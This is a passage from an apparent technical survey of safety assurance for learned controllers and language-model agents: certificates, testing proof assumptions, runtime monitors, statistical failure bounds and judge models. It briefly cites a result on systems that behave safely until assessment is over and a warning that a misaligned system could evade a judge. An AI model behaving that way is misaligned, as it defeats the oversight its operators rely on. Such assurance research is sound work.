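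The researchers also ran five older methods on the 51 problems that at least one of those methods could handle. The older methods reported certificates for 19 problems, but only 11 passed when the researchers required the exact safety conditions. The language-model method succeeded on 40 of the 51. Four of the eight certificates that failed relied on a solver result that allows a small numerical error, so they did not prove that the exact conditions held. Anyone assessing a certificate should therefore check which conditions the verifier tested, and whether it excluded any states or accepted approximate answers.

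The language model does not have to be trustworthy, because the solvers and Lean check its work. The model can change the proof but not the statement it has to prove, and the software rejects proofs with gaps or extra assumptions. People still have to trust the solvers for the statements that Lean did not check.

This makes certificates easier to find and prove, and better proof-writing models may settle some of the 24 unsolved problems. But in these tests, the model could choose a controller with a simple formula. It is harder to prove that an existing policy with millions of parameters is safe, because every statement about its actions involves the whole network. Engineers still have to supply the equations of motion, the limits on disturbances and the definition of failure, and Lean cannot check whether these match the real system.

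## Testing the assumptions behind a guarantee

A safety proof does not apply to a machine that breaks one of the proof's assumptions, so engineers need evidence that the assumptions hold. Uesato and colleagues suggested that adversarial testing could provide this evidence. A tester would search for situations in which an assumption is false, instead of searching for crashes. They did not try this in their experiments. Eight years later, Zheng, Ruchkin and Li (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still describe assurance practices as fragmented and call for connecting the evidence from testing, proof and operation.

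As a procedure, the suggestion has five steps:

1. List every assumption the proof uses.
2. Write each one as a statement about something measurable.
3. Search for violations in a simulator that is more detailed than the proof's model.
4. Count violations in records of real operation.
5. Keep checking the statements while the agent runs, and switch to a safe backup if one fails.

### Making the list

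Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe assumptions as a bridge between a model and a machine. If the assumptions hold, a guarantee proved for the model also applies to the machine. If the machine violates one, it may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as cars and robots. They sorted the assumptions using 14 labels and gave some assumptions more than one. About 54% of the labels they assigned concerned modelling, such as how the system was simplified or how accurate the model was. Only 8.5% concerned sensors or the interpretation of what they detect, even though many of the guarantees depend on accurate measurements. Li and colleagues caution that some papers may have left out assumptions for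 lack of space, and that their broadest modelling label may have absorbed some assumptions about sensing. They also found that many safety guarantees hold only from particular starting states, a condition that readers can easily miss. None of the 14 labels covers whether the specification includes every harm that matters.

An assumption can be tested only if it is specific enough for evidence to show it false. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA report (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017), lists the assumptions for an agent that learns to change gears in a car. An engineer can check some of them by measurement, such as that slopes are no steeper than 20% and that sensor readings are accurate to within 5%. Another assumption, that the engine and gearbox work as expected, doesn't specify anything to measure. An engineer could replace it with a time limit for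 completing each gear change.

Assumptions can also depend on one another. In an example from van Wesel and Goodloe, a sensor is accurate only within a certain temperature range. A cold day could make its readings wrong, and an agent that learned from them would be wrong too. Testers should vary the temperature as well as the sensor error, because one cause can violate several assumptions at once.

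The table gives a checklist for the robot that must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. The numbers are illustrative.

| Kind of assumption | Measurable statement |
|---|---|
| Dynamics | The robot's speed is within 0.05 metres per second of the commanded speed |
| Size of disturbances | The floor never slides the robot towards the wall at more than 0.1 metres per second |
| Sensing | Each distance reading is within 2 centimetres of the true distance and at most 0.2 seconds old |
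| Completeness of the specification | Every report of injury or damage describes an event that the specification counts as a failure |
| Software implementation | The installed filter gives the same answer as a reference calculation, and gives it before the next control step |
| Sameness of test and deployment | Floors, loads and lighting stay within the ranges that testers recorded |

Each kind of assumption has failed in practice or in simulation. In 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX misreported the angle of the oncoming air, and the flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up because software reused from Ariane 4 received a value too large for its 16-bit format. The value had always fitted on Ariane 4's trajectory. A specification for ACAS X that covers only two aircraft would leave out the three-aircraft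 conflicts that stress tests exposed.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, illustrates a difference between testing and deployment with the defeat devices that made cars comply with the rules during tests but not on the road. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, deliberately violated the other two kinds of assumption in simulation. They changed a robot arm's dynamics by rotating its movement commands and disturbed it by pushing its hand with a constant force.

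### Searching for violations and counting them

A simulator built from the proof's own equations cannot violate the proof's assumptions, so the tester needs one that includes effects the proof left out, such as wheel slip, worn motors and late sensor readings.

The proof for the wall robot's filter assumes that the filter knows the current distance, but in the more detailed simulator the readings arrive late. Suppose the robot starts at rest 2.5 metres from the wall and the agent always requests the highest speed the filter permits, which is d − 0.5 metres per second at a distance of d metres. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the robot never comes closer than 0.5 metres, but with a delay of 0.5 seconds it comes within about 0.42 metres and breaks the safety rule, even though the filter's formula is correct.

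At a delay of 0.2 seconds, a search for crashes would find none, but a search for violations of the proof's assumption would show that it is already false. The engineers could then repeat the proof with a delay included, install a faster sensor, or lower the permitted speed.

Violations are often easier to search for than failures, because they tend to be more common and have a natural numerical score. For example, an optimizer can look for situations that increase a reading's age, even if the robot almost never crosses the line. However, the search may return many harmless violations. The tester then has to judge which of them could occur in operation, and the engineers have to decide whether covering them justifies the more cautious behaviour that a wider assumption usually requires.

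Records of real operation show how often the assumptions are violated outside the simulator. If 3,000 independent shifts contain no violation, then by the rule of three, at most about one shift in 1,000 will contain one, with 95% confidence. Counting a shift as a violation if any assumption fails gives a single bound for the whole list. The records must be detailed enough to show a violation, and a log with one entry per second may miss a slide that lasts a tenth of a second. To check the distance sensor, engineers need a second, independent measurement, because a sensor that always reads 10 centimetres too high will produce a log that looks normal.

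### Monitoring a certificate while the agent runs

Simple thresholds are enough to monitor most of the statements in the table, but not an assumption that holds only on average. For example, a barrier function B for a system with random disturbances must not rise on average while the system is inside the safe region. Even if the certificate is valid, B can rise by chance at any single step. But if B keeps rising, the certificate may be wrong, or the machine may have changed since training.

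The monitor that Cao and colleagues published in October 2026 treats each step as a bet that B will rise:

1. Start each episode with a score M of 1.
2. Before each step, choose a stake λ between 0 and 1/B, using only what has happened so far in the episode.
3. After the step, multiply M by 1 + λ × (change in B).
4. Raise an alarm if M reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

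The upper limit on λ keeps M from going negative, because B cannot fall below zero. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so the average value of M never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. This bound holds however long the episode lasts and however often the operator checks M, whereas repeating an ordinary 5% test after every step would raise the overall false-alarm rate.

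The choice of stake affects how quickly the monitor detects a problem. Always betting the maximum, 1/B, makes M equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value. Suppose B starts at 0.4, falls to 0.01 as the robot moves to a safer position, and then climbs to 0.2 after a fault. A monitor that always bet the maximum would end with M at 0.5 and raise no alarm. If it instead bet nothing while B fell and the maximum while B climbed, M would reach 0.2/0.01 = 20 and the monitor would raise an alarm. The adaptive rule approximates this by setting the stake to the sum of recent changes in B divided by the sum of their squares, with more weight on the latest changes. It bets nothing when the sum of changes is negative.

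The researchers tested both rules on simulated systems, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. When the certificate was valid, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 4.8% with the maximum stake and 0.9% with the adaptive one, both within the 5% limit. They also tested two invalid certificates, one that had been valid until they added a disturbance and one that was wrong from the beginning. The adaptive monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of starting states with the first certificate and 79% with the second. With the maximum stake, the figures were 18% and 24%.

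An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer holds, but it does not necessarily mean that a failure is coming. In the system with the added disturbance, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs at a stricter early threshold, but none of those runs left the safe region. A machine can also fail without an alarm, because the method bounds false alarms but not missed alarms.

The researchers also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a large pretrained network. They ran it 180 times with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 runs. With the monitor set to stop the arm when it raised an alarm, the arm left in 19. In some of those runs, it left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm. The arm completed its task in only 10 runs with the monitor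 and 12 without it.

To catch faults early, the arm experiment used a lower threshold than the standard rule, starting at about 3.7 and rising to 10. This allows a false-alarm rate of up to 27%, although no fault-free run raised an alarm. With a constant threshold of 10, which limits false alarms to 10%, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs instead of 19. An operator has to choose between these risks based on the consequences of an unnecessary stop.

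Even the standard limit on false alarms applies to each episode separately, because the score restarts at 1. At α = 5%, a robot that runs 100 episodes a day could average five false alarms a day while its certificate is valid. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 episodes below 5%, the operator could raise the threshold from 20 to 20,000, but the monitor would then detect real problems later. Like a shield, the monitor relies on the robot's sensors, which may be faulty. *Science of Safe AI* names the lack of ground truth during operation as the main limit of run-time monitoring.

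### Can a world model cover an open environment?

Researchers disagree about how far this approach can extend beyond well-understood machines. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that AI systems with dangerous capabilities should have quantitative guarantees because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The proposed guarantees would be based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper ranks world models by the safety they would provide. Black-box simulators learned from data are near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited are in the middle, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics are near the top.

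Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for an open environment. Andrew Dickson, quoted in the essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that any proof will be about a severely simplified picture of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit would not stop the computer. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objects that a safety proof for an open world would require a perfect account of what is missing from the model, and that such an account is impossible.

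Supporters reply that a world model can be incomplete and still be sound. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Because human behaviour is hard to predict, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. In a reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe adds that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can permit a stated probability of harm.

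*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also shows how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, that is about 99% over 10,000 steps. To keep the risk below one in 100,000 over the same period, ε would have to be about one in a billion. The formula is sound, but someone still has to justify the value of ε, and justifying one in a billion is as hard as testing an aircraft to its failure target. According to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), researchers can now learn world models whose simplification error is measurable. That would help, provided the error is measured in conditions like those the agent will work in.

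Engineers can also reduce what has to be proved. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which a capable controller runs the machine, but a simpler backup can take over. The proof has to show only that the backup could still recover the machine after the next couple of steps. The model therefore has to predict only a short way ahead, but the backup must be reliable. A monitor compares the machine's behaviour with the model's predictions and switches to the backup if they differ.

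A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the idea of sound and useful world models "risible". The same commenter supports monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. This objection is weak, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that may stop being true, and operators need some way to notice. Another commenter asks how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology. The supporters have no good answer, and the essay concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. It proposes power grids and supply chains as better candidates.

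Driving falls between these cases. A useful world model has to exclude some behaviour, such as drivers swerving at any moment, but a real driver may still behave that way. Supporters argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to test, though they may still be false.

### What these checks cannot rule out

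A search for violations can miss them, just as a search for failures can. The detailed simulator also has its own assumptions, and the tester checks only the assumptions on the list. If the list omits the assumption that the robot's wheels stay dry, neither the search nor the monitor will check it.

Conditions can also change after testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to sharing the road. The agent may also change if it keeps learning after release. Van Wesel and Goodloe point out that this invalidates earlier verification, so engineers have to verify each update or check the agent's actions as it runs.

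A harder case is a system whose behaviour changes because the assessment is over. Singh proved in October 2026 that if a system can behave like a safe one until it passes and differently afterwards, no finite assessment can bound how often it fails after passing. More test episodes or a stricter pass mark would not help. The operator has to either keep observing the system after approval and be able to withdraw approval, or restrict in advance what the system can do.

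## Combining search and proof to bound rare failures

Random testing requires about three million episodes without a failure to show that an agent fails at most once in a million. A complete proof would require no episodes, but engineers cannot yet produce one for an agent as complicated as the simulated humanoid. Researchers have therefore tried to combine search with proof. Where this works, the bound still comes from a proof or from random sampling, and the search reduces that work or exposes mistakes in it.

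### Searching for mistakes in a draft certificate

Counterexample-guided synthesis is a way of building a certificate, such as a barrier function, by trial and correction:

1. A learner proposes a certificate that meets the safety conditions at a set of sample states.
2. A search looks for a state where the certificate breaks one of the conditions.
3. If the search finds such a state, the learner adds it to the samples and changes the certificate.
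4. If the search finds none, a complete verifier checks all the states. It either proves the certificate correct or returns a state that breaks it, and the loop continues.

Suppose a robot travels at up to 2 metres per second and must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. The learning algorithm outputs h = d − 0.5 − cv, where d is the distance to the wall, v is the approach speed and c is a learned constant. The certified region contains the states where h is at least zero, and the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared whenever it reaches the edge of that region. While it brakes, h changes at a rate of c − v. The certificate is therefore correct only if c is at least as large as the robot's top speed.

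The learner starts with c = 1, which works at its sample speeds of 0.3 and 0.8. The search tries 1.6 metres per second, where h falls at a rate of 0.6, so the learner raises c to 1.9. Now only speeds between 1.9 and 2 break the condition, and a search that tries 20 random speeds has a 36% chance of missing them all. The complete check covers every speed from 0 to 2 and finds that 2 breaks the condition. With c = 2, the rate is never negative, and the verifier accepts the certificate.

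The guarantee comes only from that last check. If the engineers had stopped when 20 random speeds revealed no problem, they would have accepted a wrong certificate. Once a certificate passes the complete check, it doesn't matter how the learner found it. The search is useful because testing one state is much faster than checking them all, and most early drafts fail quickly.

A verifier that overestimates can disrupt this loop by rejecting a correct certificate, causing the learner to revise it unnecessarily. The exact check that Ren and colleagues developed for ReLU certificates avoids this problem.

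Even a genuine violation shows only that the certificate is wrong, not that the robot is unsafe. With c = 1.9, the robot would still stop more than 2 metres from the wall. The loop may also never end, because there may be no valid certificate of the chosen form. If the robot sometimes starts 3 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, it can stop safely after 2 metres. But c must be at least 2, and the certified region at that speed then begins 4.5 metres from the wall, which excludes this starting point. The learner would need a different kind of formula, such as one with a v² term.

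If the loop succeeds and the equations of motion are correct, the failure probability is zero. The complete check has the same size limits as other proofs, so this combination does not yet work for large agents.

### Checking a simplified model, then searching for what it missed

If a policy is too complicated for a complete verifier, engineers can check a simplified model of it and then search for failures that the model left out. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, do this as follows:

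1. Record runs of the trained agent and group similar states into clusters. Build a graph with a node for each cluster and an arrow for each transition, labelled with its observed frequency.
2. Train a risk critic, a network that estimates the future safety cost of each action. Mark a node as unsafe if the estimate is above a threshold.
3. Use a model checker, a program that calculates whether the graph meets a requirement such as "reach the goal without visiting an unsafe node, with at least 95% probability". If the graph does not meet it, the model checker returns a path to an unsafe node.
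4. If the graph passes, start the agent from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk. Whenever it is in a state that resembles the recorded data, alter the state towards situations where the agent's own predictions of reward are poor.
5. Record a violation when the critic's risk estimate goes above a threshold.

They also add a fallback policy, which takes over during operation whenever the critic rates the agent's proposed action as too risky.

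The experiments used two navigation tasks (Maze and Navigation2) and a simulated insulin-dosing task, with a budget of 100 search episodes for each. The researchers ran the search even when the model checker had already found violations. The model checker found 5 to 11 violations per task, while the search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. On insulin dosing, an existing fuzzer found the most violations (100), but they were closer to the recorded data than those from the new search.

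With the fallback policy in place, the model checker found no violations in either navigation task, but the search found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. An engineer who relied on the model checker alone would have passed both agents. The graph represented the policy poorly, matching its action in about 83% of nodes in Navigation2, 51% in Maze and 37% in insulin dosing.

A simplified graph can also raise false alarms. If one recorded run goes from a corridor to a junction, and another goes from that junction into a pit, the graph contains a path from the corridor to the pit that the agent may never take. A tester should therefore replay the path on the real policy before accepting the violation, although Le and colleagues treat a violation in the graph as certain evidence that the policy is unsafe.

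The search results need similar care because the search counts high estimates of risk instead of observed collisions, and the published algorithm does not check that the agent could reach an altered state. The search and the fallback policy also depend on the same critic, so if the critic wrongly rates an action as safe, the fallback will not take over and the search will not report a violation.

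Le and colleagues also claim a PAC guarantee, which states that if the policy can violate the safety requirement, the chance of failing to detect this is at most δ. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a node that the method has flagged as high-risk.
- The critic's error stays below a fixed limit for every state and action.
- The networks that measure how unfamiliar a situation is recognize situations outside the recorded data, except with probability at most δ.

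The first assumption requires the graph to cover every reachable state from which the agent could fail, apart from those already flagged. A graph built from a limited set of recorded runs is not guaranteed to do so, and Le and colleagues cite missing transitions as a reason for adding the search. Sampling cannot establish the second assumption either, because that assumption concerns the critic's worst error over infinitely many states and actions.

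The claimed bound also does not depend on the length of the search, so by the theorem a search of one episode is no more likely to miss a violation than a search of a million. The proof assumes that the search explores every unfamiliar region, which 100 episodes cannot do. If the guarantee held, a clean result would mean, with confidence 1 − δ, that the agent has no violations, whereas 100 clean random episodes support only a bound of 3% on the failure rate. The method is a good way to find failures, but it does not bound how often they occur.

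### Turning safe tests into an upper bound

Any search for failures also produces many tests that the agent survives. Arief and colleagues use these tests to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. They assume that more extreme conditions are always at least as dangerous as milder ones, a property they call orthogonal monotonicity. Under this assumption, an agent that survives one set of conditions must also survive every milder set, so each safe test rules out failure across a range of conditions.

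Suppose a car's crashes depend only on how hard the car in front brakes and how slippery the road is, and that these are independent. The car survives three simulated tests:

| Test | Braking is harder than on | Road is more slippery than on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% of trips | 99.999% of trips |
| B | 99.9% of trips | 99.9% of trips |
| C | 99.999% of trips | 90% of trips |

Test B alone clears every trip on which both the braking and the road are milder than in the test. Together, the three tests leave about one trip in 4,600 uncleared, so the crash probability is at most that. Random testing would need about 14,000 trips without a crash to establish the same bound at 95% confidence.

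With many inputs, the boundary between cleared and uncleared conditions becomes very jagged and hard to sample from. The full method smooths it with a neural network:

1. Run the simulator on conditions chosen by any search method, and record which ones cause a crash.
2. Train a network to separate crashes from safe tests. Adjust its threshold until the region it labels safe lies entirely within the conditions that the safe tests have cleared.
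3. Treat everything outside that region as a possible crash. Find the most likely point there, then the most likely point in the part that the first does not account for, and continue until the points account for the whole region.
4. Estimate the probability of the possible-crash region by importance sampling around all of these points.

The last step needs no more simulator runs, because the network already defines the region. An optimizer can search that region completely, which avoids the hidden underestimation that occurs when importance sampling misses a cluster of failures. A poor network makes the bound looser but not wrong. Arief and colleagues prove that, with a chosen confidence, the estimate is no more than a chosen percentage below the true failure probability. They also prove that the number of samples needed grows slowly as failures become rarer.

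One test of the method used a ten-step random walk that counts as a failure if its running total goes too high. Monotonicity holds exactly here because increasing any step increases every later total. The upper bounds were valid and at most 2.5 times the true failure probability.

In their driving experiment, Arief and colleagues simulated one car following another for 60 seconds. The lead car's acceleration changed at random every four seconds, which gave 15 inputs. They report that about 1,000 simulator runs, taking about 400 seconds in total, would be enough to assess whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million. They estimate that random testing would take 3.7 months. With 10,000 samples per method, random testing produced no crashes. A simple cross-entropy method and splitting gave stable estimates, but these were probably too low because two more flexible methods gave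 higher ones. The true crash probability is unknown, so this experiment cannot confirm that the upper bound is valid.

Its validity depends on whether the system is monotone. The researchers checked this by plotting crashes against pairs of inputs drawn from five of the 15, holding the others constant. The crashes looked monotone in every plot. But five inputs form only 10 of the 105 possible pairs, and plots of two inputs cannot reveal an exception that occurs only when three change together. Arief and colleagues describe the driving task as close to monotone, and for such tasks they claim better performance in practice, not a guarantee. The shorter conference version, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021), says only that the property "appears to hold in some" safety-critical settings.

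It could plausibly fail even in car-following. If the car in front brakes hard early on, the following car slows down and may then cope better with a second braking, so a more extreme start could prevent a crash. The following car in this experiment used a fixed set of rules, and learned policies are less predictable. In the collision-avoidance networks that Bak and Tran analysed, a tiny change in the direction of the other aircraft could turn a weak left turn into a strong right turn.

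A tester can try to refute monotonicity by taking each recorded crash, making one or more inputs more extreme, and rerunning the simulation. If the agent survives, the assumption is false. But even if every rerun crashes, some crashes could remain among the conditions that the method classifies as safe. To bound the probability of these crashes at one in a million by random sampling, the tester would need three million crash-free episodes, as many as for bounding the agent's overall crash probability. The method therefore saves work only if engineers can justify monotonicity another way, for example from the physics of the system.

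### Proving one part safe and sampling the rest

Engineers can also divide the operating conditions into a part that they can prove safe and a part that they have to test. An episode can fail either outside the proven part or inside it. If it fails inside, one of the proof's assumptions must have been false. Therefore

P(failure) ≤ P(outside) × P(failure given outside) + P(assumption false).

Suppose that 0.1% of episodes fall outside the conditions proven safe, and the agent completes 3,000 random tests under those remaining conditions without a failure. By the rule of three, the chance of failure in such an episode is at most one in 1,000. Multiplying this by 0.1% bounds the overall chance of failure at one in a million per episode. Random testing over all conditions would need three million episodes without a failure to reach the same bound.

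The engineers also need evidence that the assumptions hold. Suppose they have 30,000 independent records of real operation with no violated assumption.

| Term | Evidence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Failures outside the proven part | 0.1% of episodes, with 3,000 clean tests | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Violated assumptions | 30,000 clean records | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | | About 1 in 9,900 |

The second term accounts for 99% of the total, so further tests outside the proven part would hardly change it. To reduce the assumption term to one in a million, the engineers would need three million records. If the agent itself had run in all 30,000 recorded episodes and never failed, the rule of three would give a bound of one in 10,000 without any proof.

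The total in the table is also guaranteed with only 90% confidence, because each of its two bounds could be wrong 5% of the time. If the engineers estimated the 0.1% from data, they need a third bound for it, which lowers the guaranteed confidence to 85%. For example, 30 episodes outside the proven part in 30,000 records would give an upper limit of about 0.14%. To restore 95% confidence, they could divide the permitted error equally among the three bounds, which means replacing the 3 in the rule of three with about 4.1.

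This approach saves tests only if the tester has a simulator or a test track. In a simulator, the tester can draw millions of starting situations, keep those outside the proven part, and run the agent only on those. In real operation, collecting 3,000 such episodes would require running about three million ordinary ones.

The saving also depends on what share of the operating conditions the proof covers. Clavière and colleagues proved their collision-avoidance system safe for 90.3% of starting positions and headings. If those starts made up 90.3% of real encounters, testing only the remaining conditions would reduce the number of tests roughly tenfold. A thousandfold reduction would require a proof covering 99.9% of encounters.

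### Reducing the assumption term

The divided bound is most useful when evidence about the assumptions is easier to get than evidence about failures. If an assumption concerns floor slopes or the weather, engineers can reuse existing records after the agent is retrained, whereas random tests of the old agent do not count as evidence about the new one. Data collected by other machines in the same places can also help.

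This does not work for everything in the environment. He and colleagues distinguish variables that are almost independent of the agent, such as weather, from those that respond to it, such as the actions of a person trying to defeat its safety measures. They suggest assuming the worst reasonable behaviour for the second kind, because old records cannot show how people will respond to a new agent.

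Engineers can also take into account that a violated assumption does not always lead to a failure. The assumption term then becomes

P(assumption false) × P(failure given that it is false).

Suppose the agent completes 300 simulated episodes in which an assumption is violated, and never fails. The second factor is then at most 1%, and the term falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million. But the simulated violations have to resemble real ones in kind and frequency, and the engineers' 30,000 records contain no real violations to compare them with. The engineers may be able to model late sensor readings realistically because they know how the sensor works, but they cannot model a problem that nobody has thought of.

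Physical limits are another source of evidence. If a motor cannot turn faster than a certain speed, engineers can rule out some violations without collecting records. Independently checking the motor's specification could then replace millions of episodes without a violation, but only as evidence for that speed limit.

### Why a clean search adds nothing to the bound

Even if an adversarial search runs thousands of episodes without finding a failure, it does not reduce either term in the divided bound. Both terms are probabilities under operating conditions, and the search chooses situations to provoke failures rather than to represent those conditions.

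Importance weights do not solve this problem when there are no failures to weight. Let W be the largest weight that any situation can have, meaning the largest ratio of its probability in operation to its probability in the test. If n tests produce no failures, the failure probability under the test distribution is at most 3/n. Each test failure could represent up to W failures in operation, so

P(failure) ≤ W × 3/n.

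The weights average 1 under the test distribution, so W is at least 1 and the bound cannot be tighter than the one from random testing. If a tenth of the tests are ordinary random draws and the rest concentrate on a small set of dangerous situations, W is about 10 and the bound is about ten times looser. A targeted search can find failures much faster than random testing, but it gives a weaker bound when it finds none.

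To get a stronger bound from a clean test, the tester must know from another source, such as a proof, where the agent cannot fail. If a proof shows that 99.9% of operating conditions are safe, the tester can skip them and draw every test from the remaining 0.1%. Each situation there is then 1,000 times as common in the test as in operation, so W is 0.001 and the formula gives the first term of the divided bound. Arief and colleagues instead use monotonicity to identify where the agent cannot fail.

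Search is still useful before the engineers calculate the bound. It can disprove an assumption, show that a region is not worth trying to prove safe, or find failures for the developers to repair.

### The proposal for "provable probabilistic safety"

He and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions in this way as a general approach for robots and driverless cars. They call the goal provable probabilistic safety, meaning a proof that the failure rate is below a stated limit θ. They consider this more realistic than proving that failure is impossible, and more reliable than simulator results alone. Engineers would prove safety within a region Ω and show that, outside it,

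observed failure rate + sampling error + error in the simulated machine + error in the simulated environment < θ.

This list of errors is useful because developers often report only the first two terms. The sum is an upper bound on the real failure rate outside Ω if each error term is an upper bound. Episodes that violate the assumptions count as outside Ω, so the formula needs no separate term for them. But a simulator built on the same assumptions will never generate those episodes, so their contribution becomes part of the error in the simulated environment.

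The paper's proof shows that dividing the conditions reduces only the sampling error. If 0.1% of episodes fall outside Ω, each test there replaces 1,000 tests drawn from all conditions. But the two simulation errors stay the same, because the proven region contributed no failures to either the simulated or the real failure rate. If the simulator leaves out a road layout on which the car crashes, proving other roads safe doesn't reduce the resulting error.

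He and colleagues suggest several ways to measure the simulation errors, including comparing simulated runs with real ones and estimating how much more likely each scenario is in reality than in the simulator. This ratio is infinite for a scenario that the simulator never produces. To show that the simulator understates the failure rate by less than one in a million, engineers would need either real data on a similar scale or a strong argument from physics. He and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are difficult to quantify.

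The paper describes the central limit theorem as a straightforward way to bound the sampling error. But when failures are rare, the tests may contain none, and the usual interval from this theorem then has zero width, which would suggest that the failure rate is exactly zero. Testers should use the rule of three or an exact method instead.

The paper also suggests describing situations with fewer variables, which makes proofs easier but may exclude some unusual cases. Engineers then have to treat those cases as outside Ω and need a way to recognize them. Otherwise, neither the proof nor the tests would cover them.

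He and colleagues present a roadmap but do not apply it to a complete system. Every software update requires a new proof and new tests. They suggest importance sampling as a way to keep up with updates, but say they know of no effective solution in practice.

### Scenario-based bounds

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, combine a statistical guarantee with a search for better training situations. Their method does not need to know how the environment works:

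1. Train an agent, run it N times and count the runs that violate the safety requirement.
2. Use a neural network to compress each observed state into a short list of numbers.
3. Fit a strict and a loose boundary around the states that appear safe, and use the scenario approach, a theorem about optimization from random samples, to calculate lower and upper bounds on the violation probability.
4. Find states between the two boundaries, train the agent further from starting points that lead to them, and calculate the bounds again.

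The tests used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant and the CartPole task of balancing a pole on a cart, with 1,000 runs and 99.9% confidence.

| Task | Bounds before further training | After targeted training | After ordinary further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11–41% | 9–18% | 20–45% |
| CartPole | 21–48% | 10–15% | 21–43% |

Targeted training narrowed the bounds considerably, but an upper bound of 15% is far too high for an agent that must rarely fail. More training cannot overcome the limit set by the number of runs. Even with no violations, 1,000 runs give an upper bound of about 0.7% at best, at 99.9% confidence. A bound of one in a million would require about 6.9 million clean runs, as many as ordinary random testing needs at that confidence. Fitting a boundary with several adjustable parameters requires even more runs.

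Prashant and Easwaran's simplified formula for calculating bounds is also unsafe for rare failures. If there are no violations and the boundary has one adjustable number, the formula gives a bound of zero, even after a single run. The theorem they derive it from gives about ln(1/δ)/N, where δ is the permitted chance of error and N is the number of runs. With one violation, the simplified formula gives about half the correct bound at 99.9% confidence. With 100 violations in 1,000 runs, it is roughly right. The original theorem is therefore the better choice for assessing an agent with few or no violations.

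The guarantee also assumes that the sampled runs are representative of deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption trivial, but their training procedure can break it by starting the agent in situations that lead towards danger. A bound for normal operation therefore requires new runs from ordinary starting situations.

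## Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Developers train it first on existing text and then partly by reinforcement learning. It becomes an agent when its text includes tool calls, commands that other software carries out, such as running a program or sending an email.

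The model is the policy, and each token is an action. The initial condition is the prompt and any files the agent can read. Randomness comes from sampling each token and from what the tools return. While the model only writes text, it is easier to analyse than a robot in one respect, because the next state is the old text plus the new token, so anyone with the network's weights can compute the exact probability of any response. This is no longer possible once a tool returns something from the outside world.

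Most other aspects of testing are harder for language-model agents. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. Testers seldom know how often users will send each kind of prompt, and many failures have no exact definition. Very low failure rates also matter because of the scale of use. At a billion runs a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day.

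### Defining failure with a judge

No formula defines bad medical advice the way a distance in feet can define a near-collision. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) suggest using a second language model to define a failure such as "writes buggy code". The tester gives the code to the second model, asks whether it contains bugs, and counts a failure if the answer ends in "yes". A computer can apply this definition to every run, but the definition counts as a failure whatever the second model labels as one.

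When failures are rare, the judge's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 responses and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. The measured rate will be about 100 times too high, however many tests the developers run. People can remove these false alarms by reading the flagged responses. Missed failures are harder to find because they are scattered among many harmless responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that the judge does not detect.

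### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

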